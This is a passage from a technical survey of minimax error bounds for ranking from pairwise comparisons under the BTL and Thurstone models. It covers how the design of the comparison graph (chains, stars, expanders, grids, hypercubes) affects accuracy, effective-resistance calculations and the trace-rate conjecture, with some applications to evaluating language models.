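For the squared error, the upper and lower bounds match only on some graphs. The upper bound is proportional to d/(n × spectral gap), and the lower bound is at least of order d²/n. They match if the spectral gap is of order 1/d, the largest order possible, as it is when all pairs are compared equally often. In a chain, the spectral gap is of order 1/d³, so the upper bound grows like d⁴/n and the lower bound like d³/n. For a chain of 1,000 items, they differ by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constants. Other papers use the word "tight" more loosely. Han and colleagues describe their 2026 bound as tight up to logarithmic factors, and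 only for certain sequences of graphs.

The constants can leave a very large gap between the upper and lower bounds. With 20 items, 10,000 comparisons and B = 1, maximum likelihood is guaranteed an expected Laplacian error of at most 0.17. The constants in Shah and colleagues' proof give a lower bound of 0.00000002, about ten million times smaller, but they did not try to optimise these constants. The lower bound rises to 0.00005 if the proof uses the one-eighth bound on the divergence and lists that differ in at least 3 of the 19 usable places. For comparison, the large-sample error of maximum likelihood is 0.0076 when all items are equal.

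The bounds are also sharp only up to factors that depend on B. The general upper bound contains ζ²/γ² and the lower bound contains 1/ζ, so their ratio includes a factor of ζ³/γ². In the BTL model, this factor is about 1,200 at B = 1 and 170 billion at B = 3. With the BTL-specific versions of both bounds, it is 1/γ², which is 91 at B = 1 and 164,000 at B = 3.

Part of this discrepancy comes from the lower bound itself. A larger B permits every set of scores that a smaller B permits, so the minimax risk cannot fall as B grows, yet 1/ζ does. Even without ζ, the lower bound doesn't reflect how much harder the problem becomes when items are very unequal. In the example with 20 items, every score in every candidate is within 0.01 of zero, so all matches are nearly even and therefore about as informative as possible. A lower bound that grew with B would need candidates clustered around a very unequal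 set of scores.

### Earlier bounds

Two earlier papers had bounded the error from both sides. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, mainly analysed a ranking algorithm based on a random walk. (This is Devavrat Shah, not the Nihar Shah of Shah and colleagues.) They assumed that the pairs to be compared are chosen at random and that each chosen pair meets k times. If an item has m opponents on average, their lower bound on the relative error in the strengths is proportional to 1/√(km). The guarantee for their algorithm is larger by a factor of √(log d), apart from factors that depend on how unequal the items are. They also bounded the error of maximum likelihood. In the notation used here, its squared error is, with high probability, at most

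```
36 d² log d / (γ² n)
```

This is about 72 log d times the bound of (d−1)²/(2γ²n) derived earlier for evenly spread comparisons. Shah and colleagues removed the log d from the bound on the expected error. It remains in a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − 1/d, because they bound the chance of a large error by e^(−t), which falls to 1/d only when t reaches log d.

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, considered arbitrary comparison graphs, and also rankings of more than two items at a time. Their paper dates from June 2014, the same month as the first version of Shah and colleagues' work, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). Their lower bound uses a thought experiment instead of Fano's inequality. Random impressions of the items can produce BTL outcomes, as in Thurstone's model but with a different distribution.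 Suppose an oracle revealed the impressions themselves, not just the winners. The extra information could only help, so the smallest error achievable with the oracle is a lower bound on the error without it. Each impression depends on only one item's score, so the accuracy of the estimates would depend on how often each item took part and not on whom it met. If c_1 ≤ c_2 ≤ ... ≤ c_d are the items' numbers of comparisons, the bound is

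```
expected squared error  >=  (1/c_2 + ... + 1/c_d) / [ 2 + 2π² / (B²(c_1 + c_2)) ]
```

This bound has an explicit constant and doesn't require a minimum number of comparisons, so it also covers the sparse data that Shah and colleagues' theorems exclude. It implies that the average squared error per item can be small only if the number of comparisons is at least proportional to d. Hajek and colleagues proved that a multiple of d log d comparisons is enough if the pairs are chosen at random.

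Their upper bound for maximum likelihood is proportional to log d/(n × spectral gap²). It matches their lower bound up to a factor of log d if the non-zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian are all of similar size, as they are in graphs without bottlenecks. For other graphs, the upper bound can be much weaker than Shah and colleagues' bound, which divides by the spectral gap rather than its square.

The ordering of the bounds changes when the constants are included. For 20 items, 10,000 evenly spread comparisons and B = 1, the results for squared error are:

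| Result | Applies to | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, Shah and colleagues | Any method | 0.00000009 |
| Lower bound, Hajek and colleagues | Any method | 0.0095 |
| Large-sample error for equal items | Maximum likelihood | 0.072 |
| Upper bound derived earlier, improved version | Maximum likelihood | 0.41 |
| Upper bound, Negahban and colleagues | Maximum likelihood | 391 |
| Upper bound, Hajek and colleagues | Maximum likelihood | about 2,100 |

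The two largest figures are useless as guarantees because the squared error cannot exceed 80 here. But Hajek and colleagues' lower bound is within a factor of eight of the error that maximum likelihood achieves when the items are equal.

Their upper bound also greatly overstates the effect of unequal scores. In their simulations with 1,024 items, splitting full rankings into separate pairwise comparisons multiplied the squared error by about 4 when all scores were equal and by about 6 when the scores were spread between −2 and 2. The factor in their bound that depends on B rises about 600,000-fold between the same two cases.

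Their lower bound depends only on how often each item was compared, so it can be far too low. Suppose the 20 items form two groups of ten, and only one of the 10,000 comparisons is between the groups. Each item still takes part in about 1,000 comparisons, so the bound remains about 0.0095. The true minimax risk is far higher, as the argument with two candidates shows. One candidate gives every item in the first group a score of 1 and every item in the second a score of −1, and the other candidate reverses these scores. Under both candidates, two items from the same group are equally likely to win, so only the single comparison between the groups can distinguish the candidates. The item from the better group loses that comparison 12 percent of the time. Choosing the wrong candidate implies a squared error of at least 20, so the expected squared error is at least 2.4. Shah and colleagues' bound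 reflects such a bottleneck through the term 1/(n × spectral gap).

Hajek and colleagues also derived a bound equal to 4/n times the sum of the inverses of all the Laplacian's non-zero eigenvalues. In the example with evenly spread comparisons, it is 0.072, the same as the large-sample error. But it applies only to unbiased methods, whose estimates equal the true scores on average, and maximum likelihood is generally biased. Hajek and colleagues suspected that a bound of the same form holds for every method but had no proof. Lee and Courtade (2020), in *Linear Models are Most Favorable among Generalized Linear Models*, later proved such a bound for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression.

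## Which pairs should be compared?

An experimenter who can choose the pairs must decide how to divide a fixed number n of comparisons among the pairs of d items before seeing any outcome. The choice can greatly affect the squared error, because the upper bound on that error is inversely proportional to the spectral gap. It doesn't affect the bounds on the Laplacian error, which are the same for every connected graph.

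The eigenvalues of the Laplacian sum to 2 in every design. One of them is zero, and the smallest of the other d−1 cannot exceed their average. Hence

```
spectral gap  <=  2 / (d-1)
```

and no design brings the upper bound on the squared error below order d²/n. The lower bound is also at least of order d²/n on every graph. Shah and colleagues therefore call a graph optimal if its worst-case squared error is of order d²/n. A spectral gap of order 1/d is enough to guarantee this.

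Comparing all pairs equally often reaches the limit exactly. Each pair then receives a fraction f = 2/(d(d−1)) of the comparisons. If the entries of a list v sum to zero, entry i of Lv is

```
f × [sum over j of (v_i - v_j)]  =  f d v_i  =  2 v_i / (d-1)
```

so every such list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2/(d−1). The upper and lower bounds are then both of order d²/n.

The same design is also best by other criteria. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) reviews the theory for experiments that measure differences between items numerically, with equal noise in each measurement. The covariance of the estimates in these experiments has the same form as the large-sample covariance in the BTL model with equal scores. The non-zero eigenvalues have a fixed sum, so the sum of their inverses is smallest when they are all equal. Equal eigenvalues therefore minimise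 the average variance of the estimated differences, and a similar argument shows that they minimise the variance in the worst direction and the volume of the confidence region. In the BTL model with equal scores, the large-sample squared error is 4/n times the sum of the inverse non-zero eigenvalues, so no design can bring it below 2(d−1)²/n.

Comparing every pair is often impractical, since 1,000 items make 499,500 pairs. How much less accurate are the estimates when only some pairs are compared?

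### Eight comparison graphs

Shah and colleagues calculated their bounds for several standard graphs, with the comparisons spread evenly over the edges. The table gives the two bounds without constants or factors that depend on B. Its last column gives the large-sample squared error for 64 items with equal scores, divided by the error from comparing all pairs.

| Graph | Spectral gap for large d | Upper bound | Lower bound | Do the bounds meet? | Error with 64 items |
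|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph: all pairs | 2/d | d²/n | d²/n | Yes | 1 |
| Constant-degree expander: a few opponents per item, no bottleneck | order 1/d | d²/n | d²/n | Yes | about 1.5 with four opponents each |
| Star: one hub meets every other item | 1/d | d²/n | d²/n | Yes | 2.0 |
| Hypercube: items have binary labels and meet those that differ in one digit | 4/(d log₂ d) | d² log d/n | d²/n | No | 1.2 |
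| Square grid: items meet their neighbours | π²/(2d²) | d³/n | d²/n | No | 2.3 |
| Barbell: all pairs within two halves, plus one bridge | 16/d³ | d⁴/n | d³/n | No | 9.5 |
| Cycle: a closed chain | 4π²/d³ | d⁴/n | d³/n | No | 11 |
| Path: an open chain | π²/d³ | d⁴/n | d³/n | No | 22 |

The upper and lower bounds for the path, the cycle and the barbell differ by a factor of d, but even the lower bound is of order d³/n, so these graphs cannot be optimal. Shah and colleagues could not determine whether the grid and the hypercube are optimal. They conjectured that the worst-case error follows the sum of inverse eigenvalues on every graph. If so, the hypercube is optimal and the grid's error is larger than optimal by a factor of log d.

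The path's spectral gap can be worked out exactly. Each of the d−1 neighbouring pairs receives a fraction 1/(d−1) of the comparisons, and the eigenvectors are cosine waves along the chain:

```
v_i         =  cos( π m (i - 1/2) / d )

eigenvalue  =  (2/(d-1)) (1 - cos(π m / d)),     m = 0, 1, ..., d-1
```

This holds for an item inside the chain because its two neighbours' entries add up to 2 cos(πm/d) times its own. At each end, the formula would give an imaginary extra item the same value as the last real item, so the missing neighbour makes no difference.

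The spectral gap is the eigenvalue for m = 1, whose eigenvector is half a wave that falls steadily from one end of the chain to the other. Since 1 − cos x is about x²/2 for small x, the gap is about π²/d³. The explicit upper bound (d−1)/(γ²n × spectral gap) is then about d⁴/(π²γ²n). The lower bound contains the inverse of the spectral gap, about d³/π², so it is of order d³/n. Including more eigenvalues in the lower bound doesn't improve its order, because their inverses fall off like 1/m².

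### Why chains and bridges lose accuracy

Suppose 64 items have equal scores and the budget is 6,300 comparisons. If the experimenter arranges the items in a chain and compares only neighbours, each neighbouring pair gets 100 comparisons, and the estimated difference between neighbours has a standard error of 0.2. The estimated difference between the two end items is the sum of 63 such estimates with independent errors, so its standard error is 0.2 × √63, or about 1.6. If the experimenter instead spreads the same budget over all pairs, each pair gets only about three comparisons, but there is also indirect evidence about each pair through the 62 other items. The standard error of every difference is then 0.2, the same as for neighbours in the chain.

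Foster's 1948 formula, quoted by Bailey and Cameron, explains why the two figures agree. If each edge of a connected graph is a unit resistor, the effective resistances across the edges add up to d−1. For items with equal scores, the large-sample variance of an estimated difference, averaged over the comparisons made, is therefore 4(d−1)/n on every connected graph, or 0.04 in the example. So the choice of graph changes the average precision only for pairs that are never compared, or are compared less often than others.

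A single bridge causes a different problem. A barbell with 64 items has 993 edges, so the bridge receives only about six of the 6,300 comparisons. The standard error of the difference across it is about 0.8, and every comparison between the halves inherits this error, however precise the estimates are within each half. Bailey and Cameron state the general rule as a lemma. If a fraction c of the comparisons crosses between a group of m items and the other d−m, then

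```
spectral gap  <=  c × [ 1/m + 1/(d-m) ]
```

The proof shifts all scores in one group up and all scores in the other down. Only comparisons between the groups provide information about this shift.

The barbell graph has a large error largely because its comparisons are spread evenly across its edges. Giving the bridge about 7 percent of the budget, or roughly 440 comparisons instead of six, would reduce the large-sample error from 9.5 to 1.7 times that of the complete graph.

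### Why a sparse graph can be enough

In an expander, every group of up to half the items has edges to the rest numbering at least a fixed fraction of the group's size. There is therefore no bottleneck, and many short routes connect any two items. The graph has few edges, so each pair it joins can be compared many times. With 64 items and four opponents each, there are 128 pairs, and each is compared about 49 times.

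The cost of using few opponents can be estimated from electrical resistance. Around any item in a large random graph where everyone has k opponents, the network looks like a tree. It has k edges at the first step, k(k−1) at the second and so on, and the edges at each step act like resistors in parallel. The resistance from the item to the bulk of the network is therefore

```
1/k + 1/(k(k-1)) + 1/(k(k-1)²) + ...  =  (k-1) / (k(k-2))
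```

If each item is compared with k opponents, the squared error is about (k−1)/(k−2) times that of comparing all pairs, after allowing for the larger number of comparisons per compared pair. This factor is 2 for three opponents, 1.5 for four and 1.125 for ten. It diverges for two opponents, which is consistent with the poor performance of the cycle.

An experimenter can build such a graph by shuffling the items into a circle, comparing neighbours, and repeating with a new shuffle. For 64 items and the same total number of comparisons, a single circle has 11 times the error of the complete graph, while two independent circles combined have about 1.5 times the error.

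Shah and colleagues recommend sparse expanders when data are limited. For 1,000 items, a graph that gives each item four opponents has only 2,000 pairs. When the budget allows only about one comparison per item, the best design can depend on the criterion used. Bailey and Cameron show that if the graph must be a tree, the star has both the lowest average variance and the largest spectral gap. With exactly as many edges as items and at least nine items, the cycle minimises the volume of the confidence region, but a small cycle with all remaining items attached to one of its members has a lower average variance. Bailey and Cameron also reported work in progress by Robert Johnson and Mark Walters, which suggested that random graphs with nearly equal numbers of opponents come close to the lowest average variance once the number of comparisons is a small multiple of the number of items.

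### Simulations and a crowdsourcing experiment

Shah and colleagues tested their predictions by simulating the Thurstone model with B = 1. They named five graphs (path, barbell, complete, expander and grid), although their plots show the complete graph, star, path and barbell. They drew the true scores from a normal or uniform distribution, or generated them with one of four constructions that imitate the hard cases in the lower-bound proof, each tailored to one of the plotted graphs. Each point in the plots is an average over 40 trials.

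The complete graph and the star had the smallest errors, and the path and the barbell had the largest. For the complete graph and the star, the error grew in proportion to d²/n even with scores chosen to be difficult for those graphs. The constant in front of d²/n was at most about 9, far smaller than the proofs guarantee.

They also ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small tasks for pay. Workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between pairs of cities. Each task had 140 workers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of the five graphs. In each run, the researchers fitted the Thurstone model to the answers of five randomly chosen workers and measured the squared error against the correct answers. The complete graph did best overall and the path worst.

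The experiment supports the broad ordering of the graphs but is too small to test the rates. Each graph had only about 28 workers per task, so different runs often reused the same people's answers. Shah and colleagues cautioned that real outcomes can differ from the theory when the model is misspecified, and left how misspecification affects the choice of graph to future work.

### Bottlenecks in real data

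Sports schedules often contain bottlenecks, because teams mostly play within their own league or region. Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, studied the 2011–12 season of American college football, in which 246 teams played 1,430 games. They used the unnormalised Laplacian, for which the largest possible spectral gap was 11.7. The actual schedule had a gap of 0.70, while random schedules of similar size averaged 2.89. A greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds a game between the two teams whose entries differ most in the eigenvector for the spectral gap found a schedule with a gap of 6.63.

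However, the spectral gap overstates the benefit for most teams. The new schedule's spectral gap is more than nine times as large as the old one's, but by another measure that Osting and colleagues report, the new schedule would lower the average variance of the estimated ratings by only about 18 percent. The old schedule had a few poorly measured differences between groups of teams, and the spectral gap reflects only the most poorly measured one.

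A small number of targeted comparisons can improve an existing data set. Osting and colleagues derived 8.3 million comparisons among 2,367 films from users' ratings on Yahoo. Adding 832 comparisons chosen by the greedy algorithm raised the spectral gap from 154 to 333, whereas adding 832 random ones had no appreciable effect. In a simulation based on 119 football teams, doubling the number of games reduced the error (the square root of the sum of squared errors) from 17.3 to 11.4 when the added games were targeted and to 13.3 when they were random. These simulations used numerical score differences with normal noise, not wins and losses.

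The same issue arises when people compare language models. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) resampled votes from LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. Both designs started from a random graph in which each of 30 models had ten opponents. One then added comparisons only within ten fixed groups of three, while the other added them across the whole set. After 1,650 comparisons, the median unnormalised spectral gap was 8.0 for the grouped design and 95.0 for the other; the maximum possible was 114. The experiment supported the paper's theoretical conclusion that the shape of the graph affects accuracy more than the number of comparisons per item.

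*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) instead varied the number of pairs while holding the total number of comparisons fixed. With a random tree, which used about 4 percent of the pairs, the ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the ranking from the full design. The correlation rose above 0.8 with a modestly denser graph. These correlations measure agreement with another estimate rather than with a known true ranking, but they are consistent with the theory that adding a few links to a sparse graph removes most of the extra error.

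### Choosing pairs in practice

If all items matter equally and little is known about their scores, the results support spreading comparisons evenly over all pairs. When there are too many pairs to compare them all, a random graph in which each item has a few opponents is nearly as good. If some data already exist, the next comparisons should be between the groups of items that are least connected by existing comparisons.

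The star is riskier than its place in the table suggests, because every estimate depends on one item. If the hub's score is 3 above another item's, the hub wins 95 percent of their matches, and each match carries less than a fifth as much information as an even one. The d²/n rate does not show this loss because it treats B as fixed. Developers who evaluate language models often use a star, comparing all the other models with one "anchor". *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that a good anchor reduced noise in the rankings by up to 0.19 correlation points compared with a poor one, and advised against anchors where they can be avoided. An exception is when the evaluator wants to compare a new model with each existing one and draws no conclusions about the other pairs.

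Prior knowledge of the scores can also change the best design. For a given graph, the error bound in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* is smaller when the compared items are close in strength. But if scores run evenly from −3 to 3, a comparison between two random items carries on average about half the information of one between equally strong items, so matching items of similar strength can at most roughly double the information per comparison. If each item is compared only with its closest neighbours in strength, the graph becomes a chain, which can increase the error much more than the closer matches reduce it.

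All of this advice is meant to keep the worst-case squared error over all items small, but some users have other goals. Someone who only wants to know which of two finalists among 64 items is better should use every comparison on that pair. If their scores are equal, this makes the variance of the estimated difference 63 times smaller than spreading the comparisons over all pairs. Han and colleagues analyse a less extreme design in which two hubs are each compared equally often with all the other items but never with each other. With 64 items, the effective resistance between the hubs is 31 times smaller than between two other items, so the design suits a user who cares mainly about the hubs. A user who wants only the top few items may do better still by choosing later pairs based on earlier results.

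## Can the gap between the upper and lower bounds be closed?

When items form a chain and only neighbours are compared, the bounds of Shah and colleagues put the worst-case squared error between order d³/n and order d⁴/n. For the same target error, an experimenter relying on the upper bound would collect about d times as many comparisons as one relying on the lower bound.

The upper bound probably loses this factor of d in its last step, which divides the Laplacian error by the spectral gap. That step treats the whole error as if it lay in the direction that the comparisons measure worst. But the Laplacian error, which is of order d/n, should be spread over d−1 directions, with about 1/n in each. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the Laplacian error is λ times the squared error, so the squared error in that direction is about 1/(nλ). Adding up the directions gives the rate that Shah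 and colleagues conjectured:

```
minimax squared error  is proportional to  (1/λ_2 + ... + 1/λ_d) / n  =  tr(L†) / n
```

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The constant of proportionality may depend on B but not on d, n or the graph. On the path the trace is about d³/6, so the conjecture implies that the lower bound has the right order. The smallest eigenvalue contributes 61 percent of that sum, and the upper bound in effect counts this contribution d−1 times.

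### Noisy numerical differences

Shah and colleagues proved the trace rate for an easier kind of data, in which each comparison returns the difference between two scores plus normal noise with variance 1. Least squares is the natural method here, and its error has an exact formula. Let X be the matrix with one row per comparison, containing +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. Then X'X = nL, and if ε is the list of noise terms,

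```
error of least squares   =  (nL)† X' ε
covariance of the error  =  (nL)† X'X (nL)†  =  (nL)†
expected squared error   =  tr(L†) / n
```

They also showed that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the scores are unrestricted.

Wins and losses are harder to analyse because the curvature of the log-likelihood depends on the scores. On a fixed graph, however, maximum likelihood behaves like weighted least squares as n grows, where a comparison with winning chance p has weight p(1−p). These weights lie between γ and 1/4, so the large-sample squared error lies between 4 tr(L†)/n and tr(L†)/(γn). The trace rate therefore holds on any fixed graph once n is large enough. The unresolved part of the conjecture is how large n must be, especially when there are many items.

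### Effective resistance

The trace has a physical interpretation that makes it easy to calculate. It depends on the effective resistances between items, with each comparison acting as a unit resistor. Two rules from school physics give many of these resistances:

- In series, resistances add.
- In parallel, conductances (the inverses of resistances) add.

Suppose items 1 and 2 are compared 10 times and items 2 and 3 are compared 40 times. The first group acts as 10 unit resistors in parallel, with a joint resistance of 1/10, and the second as 40, with a joint resistance of 1/40. The two groups are in series, so the resistance between items 1 and 3 is 1/10 + 1/40 = 1/8. If all scores are equal, the 50 comparisons measure the difference between items 1 and 3 as precisely as eight direct comparisons would. Adding eight direct comparisons would halve the resistance to 1/16.

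For networks that these rules can't simplify, there is a general formula. Send one unit of current in at item i and take it out at item j. By Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, the voltages v satisfy nLv = x, where x is +1 at i, −1 at j and 0 elsewhere. The resistance is the voltage difference between i and j:

```
R_ij  =  x' (nL)† x
```

This is also the variance of the least-squares estimate of the difference between items i and j, because (nL)† is the covariance of the errors. In the BTL model with equal scores, the large-sample variance is four times this.

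Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, used an identity that connects the resistances to the trace. If a list of numbers sums to zero, the sum of its squares is 1/d times the sum of the squared differences over all pairs. Applying this to the errors gives

```
tr(L†) / n  =  (1/d) × [ sum of R_ij over all pairs ]
```

So the conjectured rate is the average resistance between two items multiplied by (d−1)/2.

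The trace is easy to calculate for 100 items when the n comparisons are spread evenly over the links. On the path, each link receives n/99 comparisons and has resistance 99/n, so the resistance between items m links apart is 99m/n. The distances between all pairs add up to 166,650, so the trace is 99 × 166,650/100, or about 165,000. In the star, each link has the same resistance, but any two items other than the hub are only two links apart, so the trace is about 9,700. In the complete graph, each pair is connected by one direct link and 98 two-step routes in parallel. The resistance between any two items is then 99/n, and the trace is about 4,900.

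The next table compares these values with (d−1)/(spectral gap), the quantity in the upper bound.

| Graph with 100 items | tr(L†) | (d−1) / spectral gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 4,900 | 4,900 | 1 |
| Star | 9,700 | 9,800 | 1.01 |
| Grid, 10 by 10 | 12,100 | 182,000 | 15 |
| Barbell | 68,500 | 6.3 million | 92 |
| Path | 165,000 | 9.9 million | 60 |

### The grid and the hypercube

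The trace gives different answers for the grid and the hypercube, the two graphs whose optimality Shah and colleagues left open.

In the hypercube, only log₂ d directions have the smallest eigenvalue, while a typical eigenvalue is about (log₂ d)/2 times as large. The trace therefore approaches d²/2, the same as for the complete graph. With 1,024 items, the trace is about 600,000 for the hypercube and 523,000 for the complete graph. If the conjecture is true, the hypercube is optimal, and the factor of log d in its upper bound is an artefact.

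On the grid, current can spread in two dimensions, so the resistance between distant items grows only with the logarithm of their distance. The trace is about d² log d/(2π). The ratio of the grid's error to the complete graph's grows like (log d)/π, so multiplying the number of items by 100 adds only about 1.5 to the ratio. Under the conjecture, the grid is therefore slightly suboptimal, but far better than its upper bound of order d³/n suggests.

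### The lower half of the conjecture

The lower half of the conjecture states that no method can beat the trace rate by more than a constant factor. A theorem that Lee and Courtade proved in 2020 for generalised linear models already comes close to this. For BTL outcomes, once the shift of all scores that no comparison can detect has been removed, it becomes

```
minimax squared error  >=  (1/(π e³)) × the smaller of  4 tr(L†)/n  and  1
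```

The theorem covers scores whose squares sum to at most 1. If B is at least 1, Shah and colleagues' setup permits all these scores, so the theorem's lower bound applies there too. For any graph, once n exceeds 4 tr(L†), this bound is 63 times smaller than the large-sample error of maximum likelihood when all scores are equal.

The argument with candidate sets of scores captures only a small part of the sum of inverse eigenvalues. Lee and Courtade draw the scores at random, independently along each eigenvector, from an interval whose width is proportional to 1/√(nλ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The comparisons give only limited information about each component's position in its interval, so any method has an error of order 1/(nλ) in every direction. These errors add up to a total proportional to the whole sum of inverse eigenvalues.

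Lee and Courtade (2021), in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, then studied pairwise comparisons directly, in a framework that includes the BTL and Thurstone models. Their lower bounds are at least as strong as the earlier ones on every graph and confirm this half of the conjecture. They also proved upper bounds for maximum likelihood that match the lower bounds up to constants in many natural settings.

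The lower bound alone shows that the grid is not optimal, because the grid's worst-case error is at least of order d² log d/n for large n. Answering the question for the hypercube requires the upper bound, which means a method whose error is at most of order tr(L†)/n.

### Least squares on the log-odds

In 2019, Hendrickx and colleagues worked on the upper bound by converting wins and losses into estimates of score differences. If each compared pair meets k times and item i wins a fraction F of its matches against item j, the observed log-odds, log(F/(1−F)), is a noisy measurement of w_i − w_j. When k is large, its variance is about 1/(kp(1−p)), where p is the probability that i beats j. Their method fits the scores to these measurements by ordinary least squares, which only requires solving a system of linear equations.

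They measure error by the sine of the angle between the vectors of true and estimated strengths, not by the squared error of the scores. This sine is the relative error in the strengths after the best rescaling. If the strengths are nearly equal, the squared sine is about 1/d times the squared error of the scores. If they are very unequal, the squared sine depends mostly on the strongest items. For example, if three items have scores 3, 0 and −3 and the estimate doubles the strength of the weakest, the squared error of the scores is 0.32, but the squared sine is only 0.000006.

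Let b be the largest ratio between two strengths, at most e^(2B). Let R_max and R_avg be the largest and the average resistance when each compared pair, not each comparison, is a unit resistor. For large k, their guarantee is, with probability at least 1−δ,

```
squared sine  <=  C × min(b² R_max, b⁴ R_avg) × (1 + log(1/δ)) / k
```

The theorem requires k to be at least a multiple of E log²(d/δ), where E is the number of edges that lie on at least one path without repeated items between two items, maximized over all pairs. It also requires k to be at least a multiple of the product of b², the resistance and 1 + log(1/δ). With 100 items, δ = 0.1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the condition on E requires about 4,700 matches per pair on the path graph. On the complete graph, all 4,950 edges count towards E, so it requires about 236,000 matches per pair, or more than a billion in total.

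They also proved that every method has an expected sine of at least order √(R_avg/k) for some set of strengths. This holds once k exceeds a multiple of d × R_avg × √λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the unweighted graph's Laplacian. On the path, this requires on the order of d² matches per pair. When k is this large, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a factor that depends on b and δ.

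Ordinary least squares gives every pair the same weight, although the log-odds of a lopsided pair are much noisier. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, corrected this by weighting the pairs according to their estimated variances. If one item wins all k matches, their algorithm credits the other with half a win so that the log-odds stay finite. Their upper and lower bounds on the expected squared sine are both proportional to

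```
tr(M†) / [ k × (sum of the squared strengths) ]
```

where M is the Laplacian in which each compared pair has weight 1/(s_i + s_j)². When all strengths are equal, this expression is exactly 4 tr(L†)/(nd), the large-sample squared error per item. The lower bound applies near every set of strengths, not just the worst one, so even a method that already knew the strengths approximately could not do better. Both theorems require k to be "large enough" but give no threshold.

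The 2020 paper describes the constants in both theorems as absolute, meaning independent even of b, but with the formula as printed they must depend on b. For two items with strengths 1 and 100, the large-sample squared sine is 0.010/k and the formula gives 0.51/k, so the constant in the lower bound must shrink as b grows. For a star whose hub has strength 1 and whose many other items have strength 100, the large-sample value is about 102/k and the formula gives about 1/k, so the constant in the upper bound must grow with b. If b is bounded, this affects only the constants, and the trace rate holds for large k.

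### Maximum likelihood

Least squares on the log-odds is unsuitable for sparse data. The observed log-odds are always infinite for a pair that meets only once, and they are infinite half the time for two evenly matched items that meet twice. Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem, and Chen bounded its error in each score difference by the resistance between the two items. Summing over all pairs gives an informal bound, in which Chen leaves out logarithms and lower-order terms:

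```
squared error  <=  C × r × tr(H†)
```

Here r is the largest ratio of strengths between two items that are compared directly, and H is the unnormalised Laplacian with each comparison weighted by p(1−p). The underlying theorem requires the lower-order terms to be small enough. This holds once every compared pair has enough comparisons, but it is hard to check on a general graph.

Chen showed that the condition holds for both the path and the grid if each compared pair meets at least a multiple of r⁵ d log(d/δ) times, or about d² log d comparisons in total. On the path, summing the pairwise bounds then gives a squared error of order r² d³ log(d/δ)/n, which reduces the gap between the upper and lower bounds from a factor of d to a logarithm. Shah and colleagues' lower bounds apply only once n reaches a multiple of tr(L†), which is of order d³ on the path, so for long paths Chen's result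 holds wherever those lower bounds apply. On the grid, the same calculation improves the upper bound from order d³/n to order d² log² d/n.

For general graphs, Han and colleagues replaced Chen's condition with one that is easier to check, namely that the spectral gap of H is much larger than log² d. Their 2026 bound, summed over pairs, also gives the trace rate with an extra factor of log d. This extra factor means the bound can't settle the hypercube case, where the dispute is over a factor of log d.

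Their proof can be used to remove the logarithm. It splits the error into a linear part, which is what a single step of Newton's method from the true scores would produce, and a remainder. The logarithm arises because they bound the linear part for all pairs at once, which the squared error does not require. The expected squared length of the linear part is exactly tr(H†), which is at most tr(L†)/(γn). The remainder changes any score difference by at most a multiple of e^(2B) log² d divided by the spectral gap of H. For fixed B and large d, it follows that with probability at least 99 percent

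```
squared error  <=  C × [ tr(L†)/(γn)  +  d e^(4B) log⁴ d / (spectral gap of H)² ]
```

The first term is the conjectured rate. It dominates once n exceeds a multiple of d log⁴ d/(λ_2² tr(L†)) that grows like e^(6B). For the hypercube, this threshold is of order d log⁶ d, not far above the minimum needed to connect the items. The hypercube is therefore optimal for all n above the threshold, at least in this high-probability sense.

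The threshold is much higher for graphs with a severe bottleneck. In the barbell, the trace is of order d³, but the first term dominates only when n exceeds order d⁴ log⁴ d, so the bound does not establish the trace rate for n between these two values. Even the condition on the spectral gap can require very large samples. On a path of 100 items with equal scores, 660,000 comparisons reduce the large-sample error to about 0.1 per score, but Han and colleagues' theorem requires n to be well above 8.5 million. These results thus prove the upper half of the conjecture for large samples, but not for every graph and sample size that the conjecture covers.

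The upper and lower bounds also differ in how they depend on B. The lower bound of Lee and Courtade doesn't grow with B, while the leading term above grows like 1/γ, or roughly e^(2B). On some graphs the error does grow this fast. One example is a path with an even number of items whose scores alternate between B and −B, so that every match is as lopsided as the model permits. The large-sample error is then exactly tr(L†)/(γn), and classical theory shows that no method can do better for all scores close to these. The same holds for the hypercube and for grids with an even number of items. At B = 3 this error is about 100 times as large as for equal scores.

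## How accurately can each individual score be estimated?

A small total error can hide a large error in one score. Suppose 99 established items of equal strength have 1,000 comparisons each, and a new item of the same strength has only 10. Against well-measured opponents of equal strength, the standard error of a score after m comparisons is about 2/√m, which gives 0.06 for an established item and 0.63 for the new one. The root-mean-square error over all 100 items is only 0.09, about a seventh of the new item's standard error.

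A bound on the squared error limits the largest single error only loosely. If d errors have a typical size of s, their squares add up to ds², so a single error could be as large as √d × s. With 1,000 items, that is about 32 times the typical size. If the errors are independent and normal, the largest of 1,000 is usually only about 3.4 times the typical size. This multiple grows like √(log d), which is why log d appears in most of the results below.

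### Why the largest error is harder to bound

The proofs for the squared error bound all the errors together in one inequality. A bound on a single score has to start from that item's own equation, which sets its predicted wins equal to its actual wins. If the opponents' true scores were known, only the luck in the item's own matches would matter, and standard results on sums of independent outcomes would bound the error. But the opponents' scores are also estimates, and those estimates depend partly on the opponents' matches against this item. If the item was lucky, its opponents look weaker than they are, which affects how much credit it gets for beating them.

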